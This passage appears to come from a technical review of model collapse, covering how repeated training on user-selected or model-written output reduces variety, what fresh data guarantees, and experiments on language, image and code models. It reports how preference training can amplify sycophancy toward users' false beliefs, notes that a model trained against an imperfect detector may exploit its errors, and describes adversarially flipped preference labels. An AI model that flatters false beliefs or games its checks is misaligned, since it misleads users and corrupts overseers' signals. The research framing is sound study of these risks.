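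The threshold of one sixth reflects a mild preference, with three-to-two odds in favour of the tic. If the tic won 90% of mixed pairs, fresh replies would have to exceed 44% of the mix. The threshold also depends on the number of candidates. At three-to-two odds, it rises from one sixth with two candidates to one quarter with four.

### Where repeated selection ends

Ferbach and colleagues prove that without fresh data the model converges on the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce. In each round, the average of exp(r) rises by at least

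(K − 1)/K × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward available. The variance measures how much the model's replies differ in how well users like them. Selection uses up those differences, and once users like all the replies equally, it has nothing left to work on. The average reward reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero.

Training therefore both aligns the model with users' preferences and reduces its variety, because the final model writes only what users like best. In the example, when only one of two replies had the tic, users chose the reply without it 40% of the time, yet the final model never writes such a reply.

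Selection preserves variety among replies that tie for the highest reward, which keep their original proportions relative to one another. If users don't care whether a recipe lists its ingredients in a table or in a sentence, for example, selection leaves that balance alone. But exact ties are probably rare in open-ended writing, and even a small preference compounds if it persists. Selection can't produce a reply that the first model had no chance of writing.

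Repeated selection by users is closely linked to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues show that when users choose among very many candidates, t rounds of selection amount to a single run of RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t. The developer sets the penalty in an ordinary RLHF run, but under repeated selection it weakens without anyone choosing to change it, falling to a twelfth of its initial strength after twelve rounds.

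They illustrate the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of users. When the reward was the classifier's estimate that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The class proportions still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When selected images made up only a third of the training data and real photographs the rest, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

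### Users with different tastes

The 60% in the example could describe individual users who choose somewhat at random, or a population where 60% always prefer the tic and 40% always prefer text without it. With two candidates, both cases lead to the same equation, and the minority's preferred style disappears.

With three candidates the outcomes differ. If all users share the same slight preference, more candidates make the tic spread faster. If there are two firm groups, more candidates give the minority a better chance of finding at least one reply without the tic. The next share is then

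p′ = 0.6 × [1 − (1 − p)³] + 0.4 × p³

which settles at 80%. With four candidates it settles at about 68%, and with very many it approaches 60%, the majority's share of the population.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) develops a general theory of selection by several reward functions and proves that, under certain conditions, the model settles on a stable mixture of the competing high-reward outputs, even without fresh data. Disagreement among users can therefore preserve some variety if the developer keeps the outputs that different groups pick. Fitting one reward model to everyone's votes and keeping only the outputs it scores highest would remove this protection.

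Developers also have preferences. *The Alignment Game*, by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, models selection in two stages, one by the model's owner and one by the public. When both stages select from very many candidates, their effects on the odds of a given kind of reply multiply. A tic that users favour by three to two would stop spreading if the owner's filter favoured replies without it by the same ratio, but the owner would first have to notice it.

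### What fresh data guarantees

In the example a small amount of fresh data is enough because users only slightly prefer the tic. A guarantee that holds for any preference needs much more. Since H can't exceed K, the share of any type of reply satisfies

p′(x) ≤ (1 − η) · p_ref(x) + ηK · p(x)

If ηK is below 1, the effect of earlier rounds fades. If the first model also matches the fresh data, no reply ever becomes more than (1 − η)/(1 − ηK) times as common as it is in the fresh data. Ferbach and colleagues express this as a limit on a standard measure of distance between distributions.

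This guarantee applies only if fresh replies make up more than half of the mix when users choose between two candidates, or more than three quarters when they choose among four. With two candidates and a mix that is three-quarters fresh, no type of reply can become more than 1.5 times as common as it is in the fresh text.

Ferbach and colleagues note that reference data sampled from the first model, rather than written by people, also keeps the loop near its starting point. So a developer with no human-written replies could keep an early log in every training set, which would preserve both the first model's variety and its quirks.

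Some of the benefit of selection remains in such a mixture. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) stays above its level in the reference data by at least η(1 − η)² times the one-round gain given earlier. This factor is largest, at about 0.15, when a third of the data is picked. The result is a lower bound, so the actual improvement may be much larger.

### Which traits grow

Users may favour a reply for one reason and pass on another of its traits by accident, as happened with the classifier's confidence. The update gives a general condition for this. Let g be 1 for replies with a trait and 0 for the rest. Because H averages 1 over the model's replies, selection changes the trait's share by

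p′ − p = Cov(g, H)

The covariance is positive when people select replies with the trait more often than replies without it. The trait then spreads even if users never notice it. When the training data also includes fresh replies, the trait spreads only if this gain exceeds the dilution from fresh replies that lack it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the equivalent condition for preference training, where the reward model's score replaces the user's pick. The trait it studies is agreement with a user's false belief. This trait grows if and only if it covaries positively with a weight that rises exponentially with the score. Under light training, the condition holds when agreeing replies score higher on average than replies that correct the user. Heavier training gives the highest scores more weight, so a few agreeing replies with exceptional scores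 can be enough for the trait to grow.

For a trait that is either present or absent, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of outputs with the trait. Selection therefore does little to increase agreement with false claims in a model that almost never agrees with them.

The bias in the scores comes from the people whose comparisons trained the reward model. Shapira and colleagues show that it depends on the average log-odds of an agreeing reply beating a correcting one, not on whether agreeing replies win most comparisons. Suppose agreeing replies win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so light training would reduce agreement.

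To see how common the bias is, they added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the scores had favoured it and less common on the others. They tested only one round of selection, not a loop.

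Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies than when someone else does, because people may favour replies that agree with what they already believe. They didn't test this. In conversation logs, the judge is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt, so if the conjecture is right, selecting replies by user ratings is riskier than selecting them by independent reviewers' ratings.

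They also derive the smallest change to RLHF that prevents agreement from growing, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. The penalty only needs to be large enough to keep agreement at the starting model's level. In practice, this requires a reliable way to detect such replies, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

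### Noisy and malicious choices

Some users click carelessly, and some may want to damage the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add a group of users who choose by a different reward from the genuine users' reward. The average genuine reward still rises towards its maximum if the two rewards are positively correlated over the model's output, but it can fluctuate or fall if they are negatively correlated.

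In the two-candidate example, careless and hostile users have different effects. Suppose users prefer a clear explanation to a muddled one 60% of the time. If a fraction f of the picks are random, the clear explanation wins 0.6 − 0.1f of the pairs that contain one of each. This stays above half unless every pick is random, so careless users only slow the loop down. If a fraction f of the picks instead come from hostile users who always choose the muddled explanation, the clear one wins 0.6(1 − f) of these pairs. This falls below half when f exceeds one sixth, and the loop then favours muddled explanations.

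Wei and Zhang tested this on image generators, with simulated users who preferred some classes of picture to others. They reversed a fifth of the preference labels. When they chose the labels at random, the model usually still produced a fair number of the favoured pictures, although results varied considerably between runs. When they chose the labels to do the most damage, the model came to produce mainly the least-liked classes. Image quality did not drop much, so a developer who checked only quality could miss the attack.

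Real photographs moved the model's output back towards their own mix of classes, but not towards what users preferred. This matches Wei and Zhang's theory, in which real data alone cannot restore alignment when the hostile reward conflicts with the genuine one.

A shared bias can do the same damage without an attacker. If many users reward confident mistakes because they can't recognise them as mistakes, they select against accuracy in every round, and collecting more picks doesn't help. Developers have found similar biases in real user signals.

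### Preferences that follow the model

The theory so far assumes that users' preferences stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), preferences move a small step after each round towards the average features of the new model's output, as if people came to like what they often see.

Without fresh data, any output can then become the only one the model produces, with users' preferences fully adapted to it, if it starts with a large enough lead. In the verbal tic example, suppose the tic wins a mixed pair with probability 0.4 + 0.2p, where p is the share of replies that contain it, so people like it more as it becomes more common. The tic dies out if it starts in fewer than half of the replies and takes over if it starts in more than half. Users prefer the surviving style in both cases, so the developer can't tell from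 high satisfaction at the end whether the original users would have wanted it.

With enough fresh data, there is a single end point that doesn't depend on where the model or its users started. However, the proof requires the share of model output to be extremely small, less than a billionth of the data with the sharp preferences used in the experiments. In practice, far less fresh data was enough.

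In the main experiment, Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds, each time keeping 5,000 of 10,000 generated pictures. The share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, and cats came to dominate when they initially preferred cats. With 90% real photographs in each training set, the classes stayed close to balanced in both cases. With half real photographs, airplanes levelled off at around 50%.

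A test with text gave similar results. Wei and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on news articles in four categories and in each round kept 2,500 of the 5,000 texts it generated. With an initial preference for sports, sports articles exceeded 90% of the output by the tenth round. The language model followed the theory less closely than the image generators did, since it produced the categories unevenly even when trained only on balanced human text.

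We can learn more from these experiments about selection than about changing tastes, because the simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round and so stayed close to where they started. When Wei and colleagues raised this to 30%, airplanes came to dominate the output more slowly, because the preferences first shifted towards the still-varied output and became less selective. The simulations can't show whether real users adapt to a chatbot's style in this way, or how fast.

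The paper also shows that the kind of fresh data matters, not just the amount. The goal was to keep each of four threatened classes at 8% or more of the output. When an even mix of real photographs made up half of the training data, each class ended up between 5.9% and 7.7%. A mix concentrated on the threatened classes met the goal with only a third of the training data. For a chatbot, this suggests asking people to write the kinds of replies that users' picks are driving out, instead of collecting more human text of every kind. The method worked less well with GPT-2, where the protected category reached 14%, short of the 15% target.

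### Models that learn from each other

Developers sometimes train a model on another chatbot's conversations, as Vicuna's developers did with conversations from ChatGPT. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that learn from each other's output as well as their own. If both receive enough real data in each round, they converge to a single stable state. But giving one model more human-selected data can make either model less aligned with its users.

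In the main test, two image generators served separate groups of simulated users, one preferring warm colours and the other cool ones. Half of each model's training data was real, and half was generated images that users had picked. The researchers raised the picked share to 60% for the warm-colour model. When no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, its users' reward increased, as it would for a model on its own. In a setting where the other model supplied a larger share, the reward fell because the extra data included more pictures that suited the other model's users.

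Feedback between the models can also reverse the effect of data that push a model in the direction users want. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example with a text model and an image model, each described by two numbers. Users care only about the text model's first number, which the selected data push up by 1. But after the image model adapts to the text model and the text model adapts in turn, the net change at the stable point is −0.5.

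However, repeated retraining would never reach that stable point, because with the numbers in the example, some deviations from it grow by about 64% each time they pass through both models. A larger simulation in the same paper provides better evidence. When the two models were strongly linked, more selected data for one lowered the other's alignment, even though the update initially pointed in a helpful direction for both.

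In one experiment, a copy of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B summarised long articles, another copy paraphrased short texts, and each learned only from data that came from the other. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but each improved on the other's kind of input. A developer who tests a chatbot on one kind of request could likewise miss the effect of training on conversations about something else.

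### Selection by correctness checks

Some replies can be checked without asking anyone's opinion. Code can be run against tests, and many mathematical problems have a known answer. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) examines selection by such checks, including unreliable ones.

In their theory, a model labels examples as belonging to one of two classes and gets a fraction e of them wrong. The checker keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct labels are in the majority among those kept when (1 − e)φ > eψ, or

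e < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a new model trained on the kept labels becomes perfectly accurate if e is below this threshold and perfectly wrong if e is above it. Without a check, φ equals ψ and the threshold is 50%. A checker that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%. Even an imperfect checker raises the threshold if it rejects wrong labels more often than correct ones.

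A model's own confidence may not be a good enough guide to which of its answers are good. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix, and had it produce 50 candidate answers per problem. At least one candidate was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the problems, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%.

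A stronger model isn't always a better checker. When Llama-2 wrote news summaries, selecting them with the newer Llama-3 led to worse results than having Llama-2 select its own. The result depends on how well the checker separates good from bad outputs of the particular model that wrote them.

Correctness checks also affect variety differently from users' tastes. A check of only the final answer scores all correct replies equally, so it doesn't favour one correct style over another. A quirk can still spread if replies that have it are correct more often. If a model solves 50% of problems when it begins by restating the question and 40% when it doesn't, keeping only correct solutions multiplies the odds of a restatement by 1.25 in each round.

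*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya et al., 2025) describes a training procedure that converges to an optimal language model even when almost all of the non-synthetic data is of poor quality. The procedure draws on boosting, which combines many weak learners into a strong one by concentrating on the examples they get wrong. In the paper's experiments, focusing labelling on the hardest examples also improved results. A developer training on logs could similarly have experts check the coding or mathematics problems that the current model fails most often. A request for a cover letter has no correct answer to check against, so selection there still depends on someone's taste.

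## Experiments on lost variety and the effect of fresh data

Experiments with language models mostly support the theory that models trained repeatedly on model output lose variety unless something renews it. How fast variety declines, and whether an ordinary test would reveal the loss, depends on practical choices that the theory largely leaves out, such as the method used to sample words from the model.

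### The original experiment

Much of the later work responds to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 collection. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on the result. They continued to a ninth generation and repeated the experiment five times. The prompts always came from the original articles, so the set-up resembles a log in which the same people send the same requests every round and only the replies change.

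Their measure was perplexity on real Wikipedia text:

perplexity = exp( −average of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the human-written articles. Later generations, trained only on model output, scored 20 to 28 points higher, which would put them at about 54 to 62. They were much worse than the first model but still predicted Wikipedia text better than the untuned one.

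The samples look worse than one would expect from these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

In a second variant, Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original human text in each generation's training data and found only minor degradation. But they also trained these models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that text.

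A growing share of the generated text was very likely under the first model, as the theory of shrinking variety predicts. But there was also a growing tail of text that the first model would almost never have written, because each generation added its own errors. Repetition alone doesn't explain the decline, since the models did even worse when Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases.

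### How the choice of words affects the loop

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and chooses the most probable one, whereas chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared six ways of picking tokens, using GPT-2 (117 million weights) and SmolLM2 (360 million). Each model read 256 tokens of a Wikipedia article and wrote the next 256. Only the continuation counted towards the training loss, as is usual in fine-tuning on logs. Every generation restarted from the same base model, and the experiment ran for nine generations without human-written continuations.

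With beam search, SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 88.9. When the model instead sampled each token from its own probabilities, perplexity rose only to 14.8. Beam search may therefore explain much of the damage in the original experiment, but it can't explain all of it, because GPT-2's perplexity doubled from 29.3 to 58.6 even with random sampling.

The most revealing setting is one between these extremes. A chatbot's temperature controls how strongly it favours likely tokens: at 1 it uses its own probabilities, and below 1 it exaggerates the differences between them. Drayson and colleagues tried a temperature of 0.9, which seems close to harmless. But if each model learned its predecessor's output exactly, the exaggeration would compound. After t generations at temperature τ, the probability of a token would be

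pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1/τᵗ)

Nine generations of sampling at a temperature of 0.9 have the same effect as sampling from the first model at a temperature of 0.39. If the first model has two ways to begin a sentence and uses the rarer one once in 100 times, the ninth model would use it about once in 140,000 times.

Real models don't copy their predecessors this exactly, but the measured loss of variety was large. Drayson and colleagues scored each text by how rarely its two-, three- and four-word sequences repeated. Human text scored 89. The score for SmolLM2's output at temperature 0.9 fell from 83 to 24, and the score for GPT-2's fell from 88 to 25.

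A log contains the replies a chatbot sent, so it reflects the sampling settings as well as what the model learned. If a developer serves users at a low temperature and trains the next model on the replies, that model learns a narrower range of replies, and sampling from it at the same temperature narrows the range again. More data wouldn't slow this loss of variety because, unlike the loss in the Gaussian example, it doesn't come from incomplete samples.

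### Replacement and accumulation

Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied the two data regimes in language models as well as in the regression theory that gave the π²/6 limit. They trained the first model on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories, and trained each later generation from scratch. The models had between 9 million and 126 million weights. After each generation, the newest model wrote as many stories as the original collection contained, and these either replaced the older data or were added to it.

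The 9-million-weight model's perplexity on held-out stories began at about 6.2. Under replacement, it rose to 10.9 in the fourth generation and 18.4 in the tenth. Under accumulation, it was 5.7 in the fourth generation, slightly better than at the start. The largest model's perplexity rose from 5.5 to 9.3 under replacement and fell to 4.9 under accumulation.

At a temperature of 0.3, replacement drove perplexity close to 19,000 by the tenth generation, which means the model had almost lost the ability to predict a real story. With accumulation at the same temperature, perplexity was 5.8 in the fourth generation. Keeping the original stories evidently protected the models even when each generation wrote with much less variety than it had learned to.

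The amount of data explains only part of the difference. In a control run, Gerstgrasser and colleagues discarded the old stories but had the newest model write enough new ones to match the size of the accumulated pool. Perplexity still rose, to 8.8 in the fourth generation.

Under accumulation, later generations may have improved mainly because they trained for longer, so the improvement doesn't show that the generated stories taught them something new. Each model made a single pass over its data, so a larger pool also meant more training steps. The first models were undertrained, and with a fifth of the stories, three passes instead of one lowered the first model's perplexity from about 13 to 7.

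TinyStories also contains no human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. The experiment therefore can't measure the value of fresh human text. It shows the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it. For a chatbot, the original data could be an early log.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model tends to write. In a parallel experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an image generator on photographs of faces. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The model could still reconstruct a photograph of someone in glasses when given one, so a test of ability would miss this loss.

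Drayson and colleagues found less benefit from accumulation. They compared two training mixtures, each one-third human text. The rest came from the latest model in one mixture, and from the latest and all earlier models in the other. Including the earlier models' text made no significant difference. Unlike those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, their training sets did not keep growing. The two results are consistent if accumulation helps mainly by retaining the original text and enlarging the training set, and the older models' output contributes little.

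### Restarting and continuing

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, compared training each generation from the same base model with continuing from the previous generation's weights, over 50 generations of OPT-125M. They used 1,000 snippets of software documentation, each 64 tokens long. In every generation, the latest model wrote one continuation per snippet, and the next model trained on those continuations with no human text.

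To measure variety, they gave each model the same bank of prompts, collected several answers to each, and converted every answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They arranged these lists in a matrix and calculated

log|G| = Σ log λⱼ

where each of the 384 eigenvalues λⱼ describes how far the answers extend in one direction of meaning. If all the answers start to resemble one another, many eigenvalues approach zero and the sum drops.

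When every generation restarted from the base model, the sum fell by 139 in the first five generations and then stayed near that level, ending 151 below its starting point. When each generation continued from the previous one's weights, the sum ended 1,537 below its starting point. Averaged over the 384 eigenvalues, these drops mean that the typical eigenvalue shrank by about a third with restarting and by about 98% with continued training.

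Under continued training, the sum varied erratically between generations. It was down by 1,323 in generation 34, 305 in generation 35, and 1,285 in generation 36. The exact final value therefore means little, though most of the later generations were far below the lowest value in the restarted run.

The gap is much smaller on a simpler measure, the share of two-word sequences that were unique. That share fell from 73% to 33% with restarts and from 72% to 25% without them. Restarting preserved much more of the range of meanings, but it didn't prevent repetitive wording.

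The continued and restarted models also differed in how long they trained. Each generation made five passes over its data, so a continued model had made 250 passes by the end, while a restarted model had made only five. Some of the damage may therefore come from training so long on such small datasets, rather than from inheriting a predecessor's weights. Separating the two effects would require continuing training for equally long on the original human snippets.

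Open-ended requests seem to lose the most variety. In the restarted run, the sum for creative prompts ended 232 below its starting point, compared with 51 to 81 for the other kinds of prompt, including factual questions and requests for analogies. Gu and colleagues treat this as a rough indication because the groups contain different numbers of prompts. The difference is unsurprising, because creative requests have more possible answers to lose.

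### Code models that filter their own output

The decline is harder to dismiss as a matter of style when the models write programs. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models, with 1.1 billion to 7 billion weights, for five rounds on code that the models had written themselves. In each round, a filter selected 5,000 samples for 3,000 steps of fine-tuning. For two of the models, code-related prose made up another 20–30% of the training data.

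Some runs used no filter. Others used a fixed external rule, such as requiring programs to compile or rejecting those that were too short or repetitive. In a third group, the model judged its own output. One of these filters ranked programs by, in effect, how much more likely the model was to describe each one as "good" than "bad", and kept the top quarter.

All the models ended below where they started. HumanEval+ is a standard set of programming problems with automatic tests. These are the shares of its problems that each model solved on the first attempt:

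| Model | Before the loop | Unfiltered | Best external rule | Best self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model. Their theoretical reason is sound, since filtering by a model's own scores has no effect once the model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write. They also observed a case in which a model's scores for its own code rose while the code got worse.

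Their results give weaker support to the external rules they tried. Self-judgement did better than those rules on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On a second set of problems, MBPP+, two models finished highest with no filter. The external rules failed to keep performance up because they did not test whether a program's answers were correct. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of training samples that would execute from 33% to 90%, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. Testing each program's output would be a stronger check, closer to the correctness checks in the theory of selection.

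### Instruction tuning with verified answers

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a training loop with much stronger safeguards, using five chat models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights. In each of five iterations, the current model wrote new questions and a separate, stronger model, GPT-5 mini, verified the answers. The new examples, 500 per iteration in the main method, were added to the original human examples and all earlier generated ones. Training then restarted from the same base model.

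None of the models collapsed, but simply asking them for more questions didn't help much. After five iterations, models trained with the two plain methods of generating questions had average benchmark scores above the untrained starting model's but about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points below those of a model trained on the human examples alone.

The average can also hide gains in some skills and losses in others. Luo and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate which school mathematics skills an 8-billion-weight Llama model had mastered. After training on accumulated synthetic data, the model had improved in some of its strong skills, such as problems about money, and got worse in some of its weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. The estimates are rough because another language model labeled the skills each problem required, but they fit the regression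 theory in which frequently exercised patterns survive self-training and weak ones fade.

Their own method tries to counter this. It first has the model write questions about its weak skills, sampling each token with probability proportional to q(v) · r(v)^0.75, where q(v) is the normal probability of token v and r(v) is its rank from most to least likely. This makes unusual tokens more common, whereas a low temperature makes them rarer. The method then keeps questions on which the model's sampled answers disagree moderately, to avoid questions that are too easy or too hard.

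For all five models, the method beat training on the human examples alone, by about 0.7 to 1.0 points on average. In a longer run with one 3-billion-weight model, scores rose for nine generations, by less each time. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some outside knowledge entered the loop in each round because GPT-5 mini checked every answer.

This experiment is almost the reverse of training on a conversation log, where people write the questions and usually nobody checks the model's answers. Here the model writes the questions, and something more capable checks the answers.

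### Whether standard tests would notice

Drayson and colleagues measured both accuracy and variety, which most of the other experiments did not. For SmolLM2 at temperature 0.9, the changes over nine generations were:

| Measure | First model | Ninth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Next tokens guessed correctly | 47.9% | 46.4% |
| Perplexity | 13.4 | 23.7 |
| Variety within a text (human text scores 89) | 83 | 24 |

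A developer who tracked only accuracy, the share of correct guesses, would see a small dip even though the model had lost about 70% of its variety score. The formula for repeated sampling at a low temperature raises all the probabilities to the same power, which makes the most likely token more dominant but never changes which token is most likely. Accuracy depends only on that token, so it can stay nearly constant while the alternatives disappear. Perplexity changes more because real text often uses a token other than the model's most likely one.

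Many benchmarks, like the accuracy measure, test whether a model gives the one correct answer. They would detect the decline in the code models, whose scores fell by half or more in most runs, but could easily fail to detect that a chatbot now writes every cover letter the same way. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, an overall score would have improved, hiding the skills that declined.

It is less clear that variety falls before accuracy does. Drayson and colleagues report variety scores for the fully synthetic runs only at the beginning and the end, so their results show that variety fell further than accuracy but not which fell first. Gu and colleagues measured variety in every generation and found that it shrank from the first one onward, but they did not measure accuracy.

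A high variety score can be a sign of degraded text. When GPT-2 trained on its own randomly sampled output, its score rose from 95 to nearly 100, well above that of human text, because the output was degenerating into improbable word sequences. A separate measure of resemblance to human writing, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 90 to 7. A developer would do better to sample many replies to the same prompt and compare their variety with that of human answers, rather than seek as much variety as possible.

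### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to include some human text in every round. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined how much human text matters in a single round of pre-training. The researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch on 50 billion tokens of human text, of text by the larger model Mixtral, or of both. Perplexity on Wikipedia was 24 with only human text and 46 with only synthetic text. All three mixtures did worse than human text alone, but their perplexity was only between 26 and 31, so most of the harm came from removing the last of the human text.

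Developers can also reweight the data by training more often on some examples than on others. Zhu and colleagues tried selecting the synthetic documents whose words and word pairs most resembled those in human text, but this brought no clear improvement. The synthetic collection lacked the unusual material found in human writing, so selecting among its documents could not supply it.

Drayson and colleagues had more success because their pool contained human documents as well. They trained a detector to estimate the probability qᵢ that a machine wrote document i, and drew training examples with weights

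wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)ᵇ / Σ (1 − qⱼ)ᵇ

where a larger b favours apparently human documents more strongly. Human text made up a half or a third of the pool. With half, training on everything still made the models worse over nine generations, while the weighted draw prevented this. Across all the settings, the final models' perplexity was between 1.5% and 26% lower with weighting than without it.

Weighting even did better than discarding all the machine text with a perfect detector. However, the weighted draw contained 1.5 times as many examples as the pool, so the models trained on it also trained for longer than the ones they were compared with, which may explain part of the advantage.

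Zhu and colleagues propose token-level editing, which modifies human text instead of generating documents from scratch. A language model calculates how predictable each token in a human-written document is. Where it gives the existing token a probability of at least 99%, it draws a replacement from its eight most likely candidates. It leaves all other tokens unchanged, so the document keeps its surprising parts.

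This is a very light edit. In one of their datasets, 27% of tokens had a probability of at least 90%, so at most 27% could qualify for a redraw. If the editing model samples at its normal probabilities, a redraw returns the original token at least 99% of the time. On average, fewer than three tokens in 1,000 would then change, so it is not surprising that such text is safe to train on.

Zhu and colleagues found that training on the edited text instead of the original raised average benchmark scores by 0.3 to 2.3 points in continued pre-training on specialised text, and by up to 0.5 points in fine-tuning. However, they proved their guarantee over many generations only for linear regression, and they did not run a language model through a repeated loop. Luo and colleagues included a version of the method in their five-iteration experiment, where its average score was within 0.3 points of that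 from training on human examples alone.

| Remedy | Original or human text in training | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 10% of the original text each round | Minor rise in perplexity | Shumailov and colleagues |
| Fixed share | Half | Models still got worse | Drayson and colleagues |
| Detection and weighted draws | A half or a third of the pool | Perplexity 1.5–26% lower than without weighting | Drayson and colleagues |
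| Accumulation | A quarter by the fourth generation, all of it model-written | No rise in perplexity | Gerstgrasser and colleagues |
| Accumulation with verified answers | All the human examples, plus new ones each round | 0.5–0.9 points below human examples alone with plain generation | Luo and colleagues |
| Filtering by the model or by simple rules | No human-written programs added | All models fell below their starting scores | Song and colleagues |
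| Token-level editing | Nearly every token | Small gains in single training runs | Zhu and colleagues |

This table does not establish a safe percentage. Shumailov and colleagues judged 10% acceptable, while Drayson and colleagues saw a decline at 50%, partly because they set different standards. Drayson and colleagues count a model as collapsed if it performs worse with added synthetic text than it would if trained on the human text alone. By that standard, the minor degradation in the 10% run would probably count as collapse too.

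The human text in these experiments was also unusually helpful because it closely matched the test data. Shumailov and colleagues took it from the same articles they had used to train the first model, and tested on text from the same collection. A developer who adds web pages or books to a set of logged replies can't expect the same effect, because such text contains few examples of how to answer a user. Human-written replies would be closer to the human text used in those experiments.

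The required share of human text also depends on the sampling temperature, the amount of training and the size of the dataset, all of which differ between the studies. A low temperature makes each generation less like human text, so more human text would be needed to offset the effect.

### Detection in a conversation log

Drayson and colleagues designed their detector for web text of unknown origin. A conversation log already labels the model's replies, so the developer doesn't need a detector. The step after detection is harder with a log, because when Drayson and colleagues gave less weight to machine text, human documents took its place, but a developer who removes every model-written reply from a log has no replies left to train on.

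Detection could still be useful for text that users paste into their messages, which the labels don't cover. This matters if the developer trains on user messages, or searches them for human-written essays and emails to use as fresh data.

The detector classified 95% of documents correctly when they resembled its training data. Its accuracy fell to 86% with unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4, a model not represented in that data. Suppose half of all pasted essays were machine-written and the detector was right 86% of the time for both kinds. Then 14% of the essays it classified as human would still be machine-written. Pasted text may be even harder to classify, since people often mix their own sentences with a chatbot's.

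### What the experiments leave untested

The largest model in any of these loops had 8 billion weights, and about half of the models had fewer than half a billion. Drayson and colleagues expect larger models to degrade more, citing the theory of strong model collapse. The larger of their own two models degraded less under random sampling, but it was also several years newer and differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

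Most of the runs also used the same prompts in every generation, whereas a chatbot's users bring new requests each time. To find out how much this matters, researchers would need to run a loop with new requests in each generation and answers written only by models.

Dataset size limits the comparison. Gu and colleagues trained on 1,000 short continuations per generation, while a large provider could draw on millions of conversations. At that scale, the loss caused by incomplete samples should be much slower, but more data would not slow the loss caused by a low temperature, which would narrow every additional reply in the same way.

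The experiments also had no users to reject an answer, ask for another or correct a mistake, so the results can't show whether these reactions would restore variety or, as in the theory of selection, reduce it further.

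## Experiments on whether quirks grow across generations

A model can lose variety without becoming more flattering or using a certain phrase more often, so the experiments on variety don't show what happens to quirks. Over several generations, a quirk can fade, stay about as strong, or grow. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) compared these outcomes under different training methods. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as with rounding a number to the nearest integer.

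### Implanting a trait and following it

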